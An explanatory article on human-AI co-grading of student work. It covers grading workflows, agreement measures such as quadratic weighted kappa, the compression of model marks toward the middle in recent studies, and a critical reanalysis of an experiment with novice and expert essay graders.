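# Human-AI co-grading: how automated scores change the speed and accuracy of novice and expert graders

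## What is co-grading, and how are a grader's accuracy and reliance measured?

Co-grading is marking in which a person sees a model's score for a piece of student work and decides the final mark. The model may be a small program trained on thousands of marked essays, or a general language model such as GPT-4 that receives the marking instructions and the essay as text. Schools want help with marking written answers mainly because it takes a great deal of skilled time. But high school teachers interviewed for *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) said that even with accurate predicted scores, they would still have to review the essays for the model's errors. Researchers therefore want to know whether co-grading makes the final marks more accurate or quicker to produce, and whether the person still notices when the model is wrong.

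### One essay, four workflows

In an invented example, a sixteen-year-old argues in 150 words that schools should ban phones. The essay is fluent and correctly spelled, but it gives only one reason and no evidence. Marks run from 0 to 3. Under the rubric, the written description of what earns each mark, a 3 requires a position with well-developed support, and a position with hardly any support earns a 1. Experienced markers settle on a 1, but a scoring model proposes a 3.

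In the oldest workflow, the teacher marks alone, without seeing the automated score of 3. She reads the essay, compares it with the rubric and gives it a 1, or perhaps a 2 if its fluency impresses her. Marking takes her the full reading time, and any mistake is her own.

Suppose instead that the model's 3 is on her screen before she starts reading. This could save time, since she may only check whether 3 looks reasonable. But if she gives a 2 or a 3, nobody can tell from her mark alone whether the model's score influenced her, because she recorded no mark before seeing it.

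Reversing the order fixes that. The teacher enters her 1 before she sees the model's 3, so if she then revises her mark, the change is on record. But she has to do all the marking before the model can help. Xiao and colleagues used this order with both novice and experienced graders, and showed them the model's confidence and an explanation along with the score. Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, propose a stricter version for universities, in which the model marks in the background and the grader is alerted only when the two marks are far apart. On a four-mark scale, a two-mark gap would probably trigger a second look at the phone essay, but a one-mark gap might not.

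The fourth workflow is confidence routing. The school accepts the model's score wherever the model's stated confidence is high, and the teacher marks the rest. What happens to the phone essay then depends on a number that the system computes. If confidence is low, the essay lands on the teacher's desk. If it is high, the student gets a 3 and nobody reads the essay. Routing can remove more of the teacher's work than the other arrangements, and it is the only one of the four in which a wrong score can reach a student without passing a human reader. (Strictly speaking, the essays that skip the teacher are not co-graded at all.)

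### Where the proposed score comes from

Automated essay scoring is more than fifty years old, and *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to a system called Project Essay Grade. Developers of the early systems chose measurable features of a text by hand, such as length, vocabulary variety and sentence complexity, and fitted a statistical formula to turn them into a score. Critics objected that such features capture the surface of writing and miss its substance.

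From the 2010s researchers turned to neural networks, which learn their own features from marked essays. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) reports that the standard baseline became a pretrained language model, such as BERT, that developers train further on essays with known scores. In the newest approach, which needs little or no such training, the user gives a large language model the rubric, the essay and sometimes a few marked examples, and asks for a score. Uto notes that the specially trained models still tend to score more accurately where plenty of marked essays exist. Prompted models are attractive for co-grading because they can write out reasons that a teacher can check against the essay. Xiao and colleagues combined the two approaches in a system where a small classifier produces the score and a probability that serves as the confidence score,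 and a larger language model writes the explanation.

### The reference score is also uncertain

Measuring a grader's accuracy requires a reference score, the mark treated as correct. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), from Ofqual, England's school exam regulator, describes how exam boards set theirs. Before live marking, senior examiners choose a set of answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then mix these answers into each examiner's allocation, typically at a rate of about 5%, and the examiner marks them without knowing which they are.

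Even so, human marks often differ from the definitive mark in some subjects. Ofqual's follow-up, *Marking consistency metrics an update*, puts the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade at 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual acknowledges in the same document that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, so a single definitive mark is a strict standard, and a grade that differs from the definitive one is not necessarily wrong. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual maintained that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in comparable systems.

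To test how far qualified graders diverge, Gobrecht and colleagues had four tutors re-mark 1,600 answers from 16 university courses without seeing the official grades. The tutors' marks differed from the official ones by 29% of the available points on average, while their model's differed by 18%. Their conclusion that the model is more consistent than people is generous. The model had learned from the same university's official grades, the tutors had not yet marked exams in the courses they received, and the tutors' figure fell to 22%, against the model's 18%, when six courses with extreme re-markers were excluded. The disagreement between the humans is the better-supported finding, and it affects every study that treats one person's mark as the truth.

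Uto works out what this does to accuracy figures. He treats each human mark as the essay's true score plus a random error. Averaging two markers shrinks the error without removing it. The reliability of the averaged marks is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between essays:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_{\bar{\varepsilon}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_{\bar{\varepsilon}}^2$ the variance of the error left after averaging. A scorer who gave the true score every time would correlate with the reference scores at only $\sqrt{\rho}$.

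Uto applied this to two public collections, using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement measure explained below on which 1 is perfect. On ASAP, a widely used set of American school essays, pairs of human markers agree at 0.75 on average, and a perfect scorer would reach about 0.93. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, the figures are 0.50 and 0.82. A new marker as good as the original ones would reach about 0.81 on ASAP and 0.58 on ELLIPSE. A grader with a QWK of 0.58 could therefore be as good as a trained human on ELLIPSE but well short of one on ASAP. Uto adds that the true ceilings are lower if markers share a bias.

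Nobody can run that calculation on the essays Xiao and colleagues used, because the researchers did not learn how many experienced English teachers supplied the reference scores or how well those teachers agreed with one another.

### Exact agreement, mean error and quadratic weighted kappa

The plainest measure of accuracy is exact agreement, the share of essays on which the grader's mark equals the reference score. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two marks, whichever is higher. Most essay-scoring studies report QWK instead, which corrects for chance and penalises large misses much more than small ones. *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark of data-science tasks that includes one on essay scoring, sets out the calculation:

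$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays with reference score $i$ to which the grader gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the grader had assigned the same set of marks at random. $N$ is the number of marks on the scale, and the weight $w_{ij}$ increases with the square of the difference between $i$ and $j$. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

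Here are ten invented essays on the 0 to 3 scale, with two graders.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Grader A misses three of the ten essays by one mark each, so exact agreement is 70% and the mean error is 0.3 marks. With four marks on the scale, QWK gives a one-mark miss a weight of 1/9, so the top of the fraction is 3/9. The bottom compares each of the ten reference scores with each of A's ten marks. The squared gaps across these 100 pairs add up to 190. Dividing by the ten essays and applying the same 1/9 weight gives 19/9. QWK is therefore 1 − (3/9)/(19/9) = 1 − 3/19, or 0.84.

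Grader B scores nine essays correctly and gives a 0 to an essay worth 3. Exact agreement rises to 90%, and the mean error is still 0.3 because one three-mark error has the same average as three one-mark errors. But QWK squares each error, so B's single error counts as 9, against a total of 21 expected by chance, and QWK falls to 0.57. Whether B is the worse grader depends on how much a school minds one student losing all three marks, compared with three students each being off by one.

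The chance correction also prevents a grader from getting a high QWK by giving every essay the same score. A grader who gave all ten essays a 1 would match three of them but get a QWK of 0. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that on real collections, giving every essay the most common score can produce 60% accuracy or more while kappa stays at 0.

The same correction makes QWK awkward to compare across groups of essays. If we keep only essays 3 to 8, whose reference scores are all 1 or 2, Grader A matches four of the six (67%) and her mean error is 0.33. Both are close to her results on the full set, but her QWK drops from 0.84 to 0.33. This happens because the bottom of the fraction shrinks. If we leave out the ninths, it equals the number of essays times the sum of the variance of the reference scores, the variance of the grader's marks, and the squared difference between their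 averages. For all ten essays that is 10 × (1.05 + 0.84 + 0.01) = 19. For the middle six it is 6 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 3. The formula therefore compares the same one-mark error with far less spread.

Uto's approximation leads to the same conclusion. It expresses QWK as the correlation between two sets of marks, multiplied by a factor that reaches 1 when their averages and spreads match. When essays differ little in true quality and markers err as much as before, the correlation falls, and so does QWK. Co-grading researchers sometimes report QWK separately for the essays on which the model has low confidence. If those essays cluster in the middle of the scale, their QWK can be lower even if people marked them just as accurately. Readers need the mean error or the spread of scores to tell whether accuracy fell.

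In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena construct 1,000 pairs of marks that match in more than 99% of cases but have a QWK of only 0.49, because nearly every mark is a 9. They also show that when more of the matches in an ASAP essay set are concentrated on a single score, with exact agreement held at 66%, QWK falls from 0.77 to 0.60, below the 0.70 that developers commonly treat as the minimum for an acceptable scoring system. The length of the scale matters too. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists two ASAP sets with the same QWK of 0.72, but exact agreement is 65% on one and 29% on the other, whose scale is about twice as long.

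Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, add dataset size to the conditions that can make QWK unstable, and recommend other chance-corrected measures. An easier remedy is to report a second measure alongside QWK. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports adjacent agreement, the share of essays on which two marks differ by no more than one. In the invented example, adjacent agreement is 100% for Grader A and 90% for Grader B.

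### Measuring reliance on the model

None of these measures can show why a grader was wrong. To find out why, researchers look at cases where the model's score is wrong, and they use several terms that overlap in everyday speech.

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's estimate to shift toward a number they have already seen, whoever supplied it. The teacher who would have given the phone essay a 1 sees the model's 3, thinks it too high, and settles on 2. The model's score raised hers even though she rejected it. A 3 pencilled in the margin by a colleague could have the same effect.

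Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Here the teacher reads the essay, has the rubric, and could see that the student offers no evidence, but she enters 3 because the system proposed it.

Experimenters usually measure over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person also ends up wrong. Say a teacher co-grades twenty essays and the model's score is wrong on five. If her final mark is wrong on three of those five, her over-reliance is 60%. A second measure is needed for the fifteen essays on which the model was right, because a teacher could lower her over-reliance by ignoring the model altogether and lose its good advice.

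Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. For example, if a teacher's mean error is 0.4 marks alone and the model's is 0.3, a mean error of 0.2 together is complementary. A mean error of 0.35 together is not complementary because, although the teacher has improved, the model alone would have been more accurate.

A grader whose wrong mark matches a wrong automated score might have given the same mark unaided, so the match alone doesn't show automation bias. Suppose 100 teachers mark the phone essay with the 3 in view, and 40 of them give it a 3. Another 100, assigned at random, mark it without seeing a score, and 25 of them also give it a 3 because the fluent English misleads them. The displayed score then accounts for about 15 of the 40. If only 2 of the unaided teachers had given a 3, it would account for about 38. Without the unaided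 group, a researcher would report 40 in both cases. The over-reliance percentage also includes errors that graders would have made anyway.

Recording a teacher's own mark before she sees the model's allows a comparison with the mark she gives afterward, but some graders change their minds on any second reading. To separate that from the effect of the score, the experiment needs a group that rereads the work without seeing a score. To distinguish automation bias from ordinary anchoring, it also needs a group that sees the same score but believes another teacher gave it.

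## What mistakes do current models make that a grader must catch?

The quality of a model's scores depends heavily on the kind of work being graded. One large test from 2026 found that three leading models agreed poorly with human marks on psychology essays, while another from the same year found that a slightly newer model agreed closely with examiners on handwritten physics papers.

### Psychology essays at three universities

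The essay test comes from OpRaise, a Cambridge-led research project. For its *AI in University Assessment*, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology essays from their degrees that staff had already marked. In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark every essay out of 100, without showing the models any marked examples. They give the full method in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026).

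The researchers tuned their instructions more than most lecturers would, trying 27 versions on a fifth of the essays. The versions differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they stated the usual distribution of grades, and whether the model had to score each criterion separately or choose a degree class first. For each model, the researchers then tested the version with the smallest error on the remaining 608 essays.

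UK universities group marks into classes. A First is 70 or above, an upper second is 60 to 69, a lower second is 50 to 59, a Third is 40 to 49, and anything lower is a fail. The table compares the human marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks.

| University | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
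| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.34 |

OpRaise's summary rounds the range of class agreement to 35–65%. Even the higher figures are less impressive than they look. At Cambridge, 53% of the test essays had a human mark in the 60s, so a grader who gave every essay a 65 would have matched the human class 53% of the time. At Manchester Metropolitan, giving every essay a 65 would have matched about 36%, slightly more than the models did. The models' quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was still above 0, so their marks did carry some information about which essays were better.

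Corsi and colleagues compare the models with published correlations between pairs of human markers on comparable work, which range from 0.47 to 0.93. The averaged model marks had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan. Only the Manchester Metropolitan correlation was below the human range. That range comes from other work because nobody independently marked these essays a second time.

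The models' average error was larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, which makes it harder to rely on validation done at another university. Manchester Metropolitan had more essays at the extremes, where the models did worst, but this explained only 12% of the gap. Most of the difference arose because the models marked essays of the same class less accurately there. The assignments or the students' writing may be responsible, or the human marks there may be less consistent. The data cannot separate these explanations.

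### The pull to the middle

All three models bunched their marks around 60. On average, they gave 11.6 points too many to essays that human markers had placed below 50, and 11.9 too few to First-class essays. The errors were much smaller in between, with marks 2.9 points too high for essays in the 50s, 1.7 too low for those from 60 to 64, and 3.9 too low for those from 65 to 69. When human markers put two essays 10 points apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart.

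Most of this compression looks real, though some would appear with any second marker. The slope that links one marker's scores to another's equals their correlation multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. Two people who use the same spread of marks and correlate at 0.7 will therefore have a slope of 0.7. The second will seem to pull the first one's extreme marks toward the middle, because some of the first marker's highest marks were too generous and some of the lowest too harsh. But the models' slopes were between 0.25 and 0.30, well below what even the least consistent human pairs would produce with equal spreads. The models' marks also varied less, with standard deviations between 46% and 83% of the human ones.

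Older models had the same problem. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays, each marked by a single academic. The models gave about 16 points more than the human marker to an essay the human had marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to one marked at 80. The paper came out in August 2026, but both models are old enough that its results are best treated as historical. *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported a gap of 40 marks on one essay, but only for the essay's organisation. The largest gap in an overall mark was 24.

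The pull toward middle scores also appears on shorter work, where overall agreement is better. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), an open-weight Gemma model sorted 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test into three score bands and placed 78% correctly. It was correct on 85% of the medium essays but only 58% of the low ones.

Telling a model to stop bunching its marks does not seem to work. Corsi and colleagues did this in some of their prompts, and none of the three models improved. Marked examples are more promising. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system that looks up essays with known scores before it marks a new one. It was tested on American school essays that at least one human had given the lowest or highest possible mark for some trait. Its average error on these was about 1 point, while simpler systems without examples had an average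 error of more than 1.5. Having several models debate the mark without examples helped much less. But when Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT human marks and feedback as context, the gains were small and inconsistent, so a school would have to check whether examples help with its own essays.

OpRaise also reports that the models gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, said in an ai@cam announcement (2026) that relying heavily on the models would favour linguistic style over substance. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that model marks cluster toward the middle. The averaged model marks correlated with 20 of 33 measurable text features and the human marks with only five, but averaging three models removes noise, which tends to strengthen such correlations. The difference also largely disappeared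 at Nottingham. Still, graders have reason to be suspicious of a fluent essay with little support, like the phone essay in the opening example.

### Why the physics results look so much better

Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, gave GPT-5.5 scans of 520 exam submissions: 350 from a national round of the Indian Physics Olympiad, 130 from the camp that selects the national team, and 40 from a university quantum mechanics exam. The model received the questions, solutions and official rubrics, but no human marks. Correlations between its total scores and the official ones ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. At the selection camp, where 26 candidates each sat five exam papers, the model's top five were the same students the examiners had chosen, but in a different order.

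These totals hide a lot of disagreement. A correlation ignores any constant difference between two markers, and in the first round the model gave higher marks than the examiners on average in every comparison. On the quantum mechanics exam, its totals differed from the official ones by an average of 9.4% of the available marks. It matched the official mark exactly on 63% of 7,058 question parts, but on only 25% of those where the examiners had given partial credit.

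The researchers then studied the disagreements, revised the instructions and ran the grading again. Exact agreement rose to 70% overall and 33% on partial credit, and the quantum mechanics gap fell to 3.8%. They acknowledge that the improvement may be smaller on a new exam, because they tested the revised instructions on the same exam papers that had prompted the revisions. Some of the remaining errors carried a high-confidence label.

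The contrast with OpRaise is partly due to the task. A psychology essay gets one overall judgement, whereas a physics exam has many parts, each worth a few marks, so an error on one part barely changes the total and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This cancellation can hide grading errors that matter when small differences in marks are important. In the national olympiad round, the model's top ten initially included only three of the examiners' top ten, and seven after the revisions.

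The rubrics also differ. The physics rubrics specified partial credit, common errors and acceptable alternative solutions. Where a rubric was vague, the model often gave credit for work that only looked right. One quantum mechanics question offered 2 of its 3 points for a detailed mathematical description and left examiners to decide how many points an incomplete answer deserved. When the researchers split the 3 points into five specific items, the average gap fell from 1.1 to 0.4 points and exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%.

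In OpRaise, supplying the full psychology rubric improved none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by about 1.3 points. A plausible reason, suggested by Kay and colleagues, is that essay rubrics often separate the top levels with words such as "good" and "excellent", which a model cannot easily tie to anything in the text.

The physics reference scores were probably more reliable too. One examiner marked each question, a second checked the marking, and they settled any concerns before releasing the marks. Students could ask for a regrade or discuss their marks. The OpRaise essays also had moderated marks, but moderation cannot make an essay rubric as specific as a physics one. Pathak and colleagues cite an experiment in which four instructors marked 20 physics answers. On middling answers, their agreement rose from 0.28 with a general rubric to 0.89 with a checklist, where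 1 is perfect agreement. A detailed mark scheme can therefore improve the human marks as well as the model's.

Nobody has run GPT-5.5 on the OpRaise essays, so the newer model may also partly explain the better results. The subject being physics is not enough to explain them. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that earlier models gave physics marks that were too high and too close together, even with a mark scheme. ChatGPT-o1's marks rose by only about 1 point for every 10-point rise in the human marks.

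### What a small marked sample can fix

If a model is consistently harsh or generous, a school can correct for it cheaply. A teacher marks a sample of $n$ essays without seeing the model's scores, and the school calculates the average difference:

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's mark for essay $i$ and $h_i$ is the teacher's. The school then subtracts the offset $b$ from each of the model's marks.

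In an invented example, a teacher gives three essays 50, 62 and 74, and a model gives them 58, 56 and 63. The model's scores are 3 points too low on average, so the correction adds 3 to each, producing 61, 59 and 66. The average gap between the model's and the teacher's scores falls from 8.3 points to 7.3. But the weakest essay is now 11 points too high instead of 8, and it still ranks above the essay the teacher gave 62, because adding the same number to every score cannot change their order.

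OpRaise's results follow this pattern. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its average gap from 7.4 to 6.7 and raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Gemini's average mark was already nearly right, and adjusting its marks did not reliably improve its results.

Corsi and colleagues also tried to undo the compression by stretching the marks away from the middle. For Claude, this raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average gap to 7.6, slightly worse than with no correction. Stretching enlarges the model's mistakes along with the real differences between essays. If the model wrongly places a good essay below the middle, stretching lowers its mark further.

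*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect that an older open-weight model is harsh or generous. The median was 5 or 10 essays, depending on the collection, but one case needed 1,460. Estimating the offset accurately takes more essays than detecting it. At Manchester Metropolitan, Claude's marks were 3.4 points too low on average, and its individual errors had a standard deviation of about 10. A random sample of 25 essays would therefore estimate the offset only to within about 4 points either way, and a sample of 100 to within about 2. Stretching the marks also requires enough human-marked examples. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which tested models as judges of text more generally, rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items.

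A school also has to measure the offset again whenever the setup changes. In the bioscience study, GPT-5.1 Instant scored essays 3.6 points too low on average when given only the rubric. With the same rubric but the essays entered one after another in a single chat, it scored them 7.3 points too high.

### Why errors in the same direction are hard to spot

After an offset correction, the grader still has to catch the compressed marks at the top and bottom of the scale, and checking them against another model does not help much. All three OpRaise models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. The models' marks agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. Running the same model again does not help much either, because it usually returns nearly the same mark.

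None of these researchers showed the scores to graders, so the effect on graders can only be inferred. OpRaise lists inappropriate deference to AI marks as a question for further research. Suppose a teacher has ten essays that each deserve about 74. If the model's errors were scattered, some essays would get an 86 and others a 62, and the contrast would give her a reason to distrust the scores. If the model instead pulled marks toward the middle, all ten would get about 62. That is a believable mark for a competent essay, and she sees the essays one at a time, so she would have to look at the marks for the whole class to notice that the Firsts were missing.

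If anchoring leads her to settle on 68, she corrects half the error, but the student still misses a First. The other nine students will miss one too if she makes the same compromise each time.

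## Do novices and experts grade more accurately with a model's scores?

In the most direct experiment so far, trainee teachers became much more accurate after seeing a model's scores, but they were still less accurate than the model alone. Experienced teachers seem to have improved a little, but only five took part, which is too few to be sure.

### How the experiment worked

Xiao and colleagues recruited ten novices and five experts in Beijing. The novices were students at a teacher-training university, aged 19 to 23, who planned to teach in high schools and had never graded high school essays. The experts had taught English in high schools for 8 to 20 years. Everyone practised with the rubric beforehand and was paid.

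All fifteen marked the same 50 essays on one topic, which the researchers drew at random from a large collection of English essays by Chinese high school students. Essays in the collection average about 120 words, and marks run from 0 to 20, with 8 for content, 8 for language and 4 for structure. Much of the language mark depends on the number of errors. An essay with two errors or fewer can earn all 8 marks, and one with more than twelve earns 2 at most. The task is therefore closer to marking the physics papers, with their itemised mark schemes, than to giving a psychology essay one overall mark, so the results may not apply to longer and more open-ended work.

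The graders first marked the essays unaided. They then saw the model's score, its confidence and an explanation, and could revise their marks.

The system dates from 2024 and is small by current standards. It uses LLaMA3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on marked essays. The classifier, or "fast" part, uses LLaMA3's numerical representation of an essay to give each possible score a probability, which serves as the confidence score. When confidence is low, the system uses the "slow" part, in which LLaMA3 writes an explanation and then gives its own score. The marked essays came without explanations, so the researchers had GPT-4 write some to train the slow part.

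The slow part scores much less accurately than the fast part. On ASAP, a set of American school essays, the fast part had an average QWK of 0.72 and the slow part 0.57. Combining them left the average at 0.72. The slow part also writes the explanations, so a grader who reads a persuasive one is reading the output of the less accurate part. Xiao and colleagues checked the explanations' quality by asking crowdworkers to compare 20 of them with GPT-4's. The crowdworkers preferred the system's explanation in 35% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 25%, and rated the other 40% as ties. But their preferences do not show that an explanation gives the right reasons for a score.

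### Two sets of results for the experts

The paper has at least two versions, which report different results for experts. In the June 2024 version, the scores that graders saw came from the LLaMA3 system. In the other, which appears to be earlier, they came from a group of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. That version mentions scores and explanations but not confidence scores. The table gives the average QWK in each version.

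| | June 2024 version | GPT-3.5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Novices alone | 0.5256 | 0.5256 |
| Novices with the model | 0.6609 | 0.6609 |
| Experts alone | 0.7117 | 0.6965 |
| Experts with the model | 0.7734 | 0.7360 |
| Model alone | 0.7302 | Above both assisted groups |

The novices' gain of 0.135 is statistically significant in both versions (p just under 0.01), but the experts' gain is not significant in either (p = 0.13 in the June version and 0.37 in the other).

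The two versions name different models, yet the novices' assisted result is oddly identical to four decimal places. The change in the experts' unaided result is also odd, because they gave those marks before seeing any model's score. The expert data or their analysis must have changed between versions. The rest of this section uses the June figures unless otherwise noted, but the expert results deserve less confidence than four decimal places suggest.

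The disagreement matters most for complementary performance. In the June results, the assisted experts did better than the model alone, with a QWK of 0.77 against 0.73, but in the GPT-3.5 version no group did. Even the June result is fragile. If the experts' scores varied about as much with help as without it, the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.026 for the average of five experts, so their 0.043 lead over the model is less than two standard errors.

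The novices did not achieve complementary performance in either version. With the model's help they reached 0.66, which was better than they did without it but about 0.07 below the model alone. On average, their revisions made the model's scores less accurate. A school choosing between a novice with the model and the model alone would get more accurate marks from the model alone, though nobody would be checking them.

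### Why novices fell short of the model

In the GPT-3.5 version, novices changed 69.5% of their marks, and 60% of those changes brought the mark closer to the reference score. Experts changed only 26%, but 84.6% of their changes were improvements. For every 100 essays, a novice therefore improved about 42 marks and made about 28 worse, while an expert improved 22 and failed to improve 4.

By that count, the experts did slightly better, with 18 net improvements to the novices' 14. But the novices' QWK rose far more, probably because they started with larger errors, which QWK weights more heavily.

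Novices would understandably struggle to choose between the two scores, since deciding whether their own 9 or the model's 13 is closer to the right score takes much the same skill as marking the essay. Xiao and colleagues also calculated how well a grader would do by always picking whichever of the two marks was closer to the reference score. For one expert, this came to 0.80. No real grader could follow that rule, because it requires knowing the right answer, but the result shows that the two sets of marks together contained more useful information than the experts used.

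The researchers ran the same test on GPT-4, giving it the other system's scores and explanations and asking it to mark the essays again. GPT-4 had a QWK of 0.67 without this feedback and did not improve substantially with it, and its content and language scores got slightly worse. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people make better use of such feedback than GPT-4 does. That is reasonable given this comparison, but they tested only a single prompt and a model that is now several generations old.

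### Did the novices reach expert level?

Xiao and colleagues say that the model's feedback raised novices to the level of experts. They base this on finding no significant difference between novices with the model (0.66) and experts without it (0.71; p = 0.27).

A non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality, particularly with groups of ten and five. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.15 to +0.04, so the assisted novices could have been slightly better than the experts or as much as 0.15 worse. The gap was 0.19 before the novices had any help, so the data are compatible with the model having closed all of it or only about a fifth.

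To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then test whether the true difference is smaller. Suppose that limit is a QWK difference of 0.05. If graders varied as much as they did here and the groups really were equal, a study would need about 45 graders per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

The best single estimate is still encouraging, with novices closing almost three quarters of the gap on average, from 0.19 to 0.05. But this comparison gives the model only to the novices. If a school gives it to all its graders, the figures are 0.66 for novices and 0.77 for experts, a gap of 0.11. Someone deciding whether to hire experienced graders would need this second comparison.

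### What else could have raised the novices' scores

No group reviewed its grades without the model, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering. This is a bigger problem for novices than for experts. A first-time grader may well be too harsh or inconsistent on the first few essays, and she has a better idea of what a typical essay looks like after reading the rest. Reviewing her grades would probably make them more accurate even without the model.

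I would not expect this to explain a gain as large as 0.135, but there is no way to check from these data.

The model may also have taught the novices how generous to be, without making them any better at telling good essays from weak ones. QWK can be written as

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,s_g s_r}{s_g^2 + s_r^2 + (m_g - m_r)^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the reference scores, $s_g$ and $s_r$ are their standard deviations, and $m_g$ and $m_r$ are their averages. Take an invented novice whose marks correlate with the reference scores at 0.75. Both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 3, but hers are 3 marks too low on average. Her QWK is 0.75 × 18/27, or 0.50. If the model's scores lead her to raise all her marks by 2, she is only 1 mark too low, and her QWK becomes 0.75 × 18/19, or 0.71. She still ranks the essays exactly as she did before.

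That improvement is larger than the one the real novices made. A school could perhaps produce it without a model by giving new graders a dozen marked essays to compare with their own marks. Average QWK cannot show how much of the novices' gain was of this kind. Each grader's average mark before and after would answer much of that question.

### The p-values treat each grader as two people

The same ten novices marked the essays with and without the model, so their results come in pairs. A paired test measures how much each novice's results changed, while an unpaired test treats the two sets of results as if they came from different people.

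The published statistics suggest that the test was unpaired. For the novices, the GPT-3.5 version gives a t statistic of 2.888 and a p-value of 0.0098. The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, and its p-value depends on the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of independent observations. Two separate groups of ten have 18 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.0098, while ten pairs have 9, which would give about 0.018. The experts' statistics and the p-values in the June version also match an unpaired test.

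The choice of test affects the standard error as well. For $n$ graders measured twice, the correct standard error of the average change is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{n}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the graders' QWK before and after, and $r$ is now the correlation between each grader's QWK before and after. The unpaired test leaves out the last term. If graders with higher QWK before also tended to have higher QWK after, $r$ is positive and the unpaired test overstates the uncertainty.

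The conclusion probably holds for novices. If $r$ were zero, the p-value would be 0.018, and any positive correlation would lower it. The conclusion would be doubtful only if the model's help tended to reverse the novices' ranking, making the weakest graders the strongest.

The experts' result could change more. Their June p-value of 0.13 corresponds to a t statistic of about 1.7. If their results before and after had equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, the paired test would give a p-value of about 0.08. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 0.02. The wrong test may therefore have missed a statistically significant improvement in the June data. That improvement would still be based on five people, and the gain is 0.04 instead of 0.06 in the other version of the paper.

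One poor grader can noticeably lower the accuracy of a group that small. The GPT-3.5 version reports unexpectedly low expert accuracy on structure, which the experts considered the most ambiguous part of the rubric. The researchers traced the result to one expert, and without that person the group's accuracy returned to the expected level.

Neither kind of test accounts for the choice of essays. Every grader saw the same 50 essays with the same model scores, so a p-value indicates whether the result might hold for other graders marking these essays. If the model happened to do unusually well on this topic, all fifteen graders benefited. Xiao and colleagues published the study in the peer-reviewed proceedings of a 2025 learning analytics conference. The GPT-3.5 version lists as limitations the number of essays, the number of graders, and the use of essays from only one semester's final exam.

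### When experts agree more with each other

The experts' marks also became less spread out after they saw the model's scores, especially for language. Xiao and colleagues see this as a benefit because a student's mark then depends less on who grades the essay. But graders who move toward the same score will agree more even if that score is wrong.

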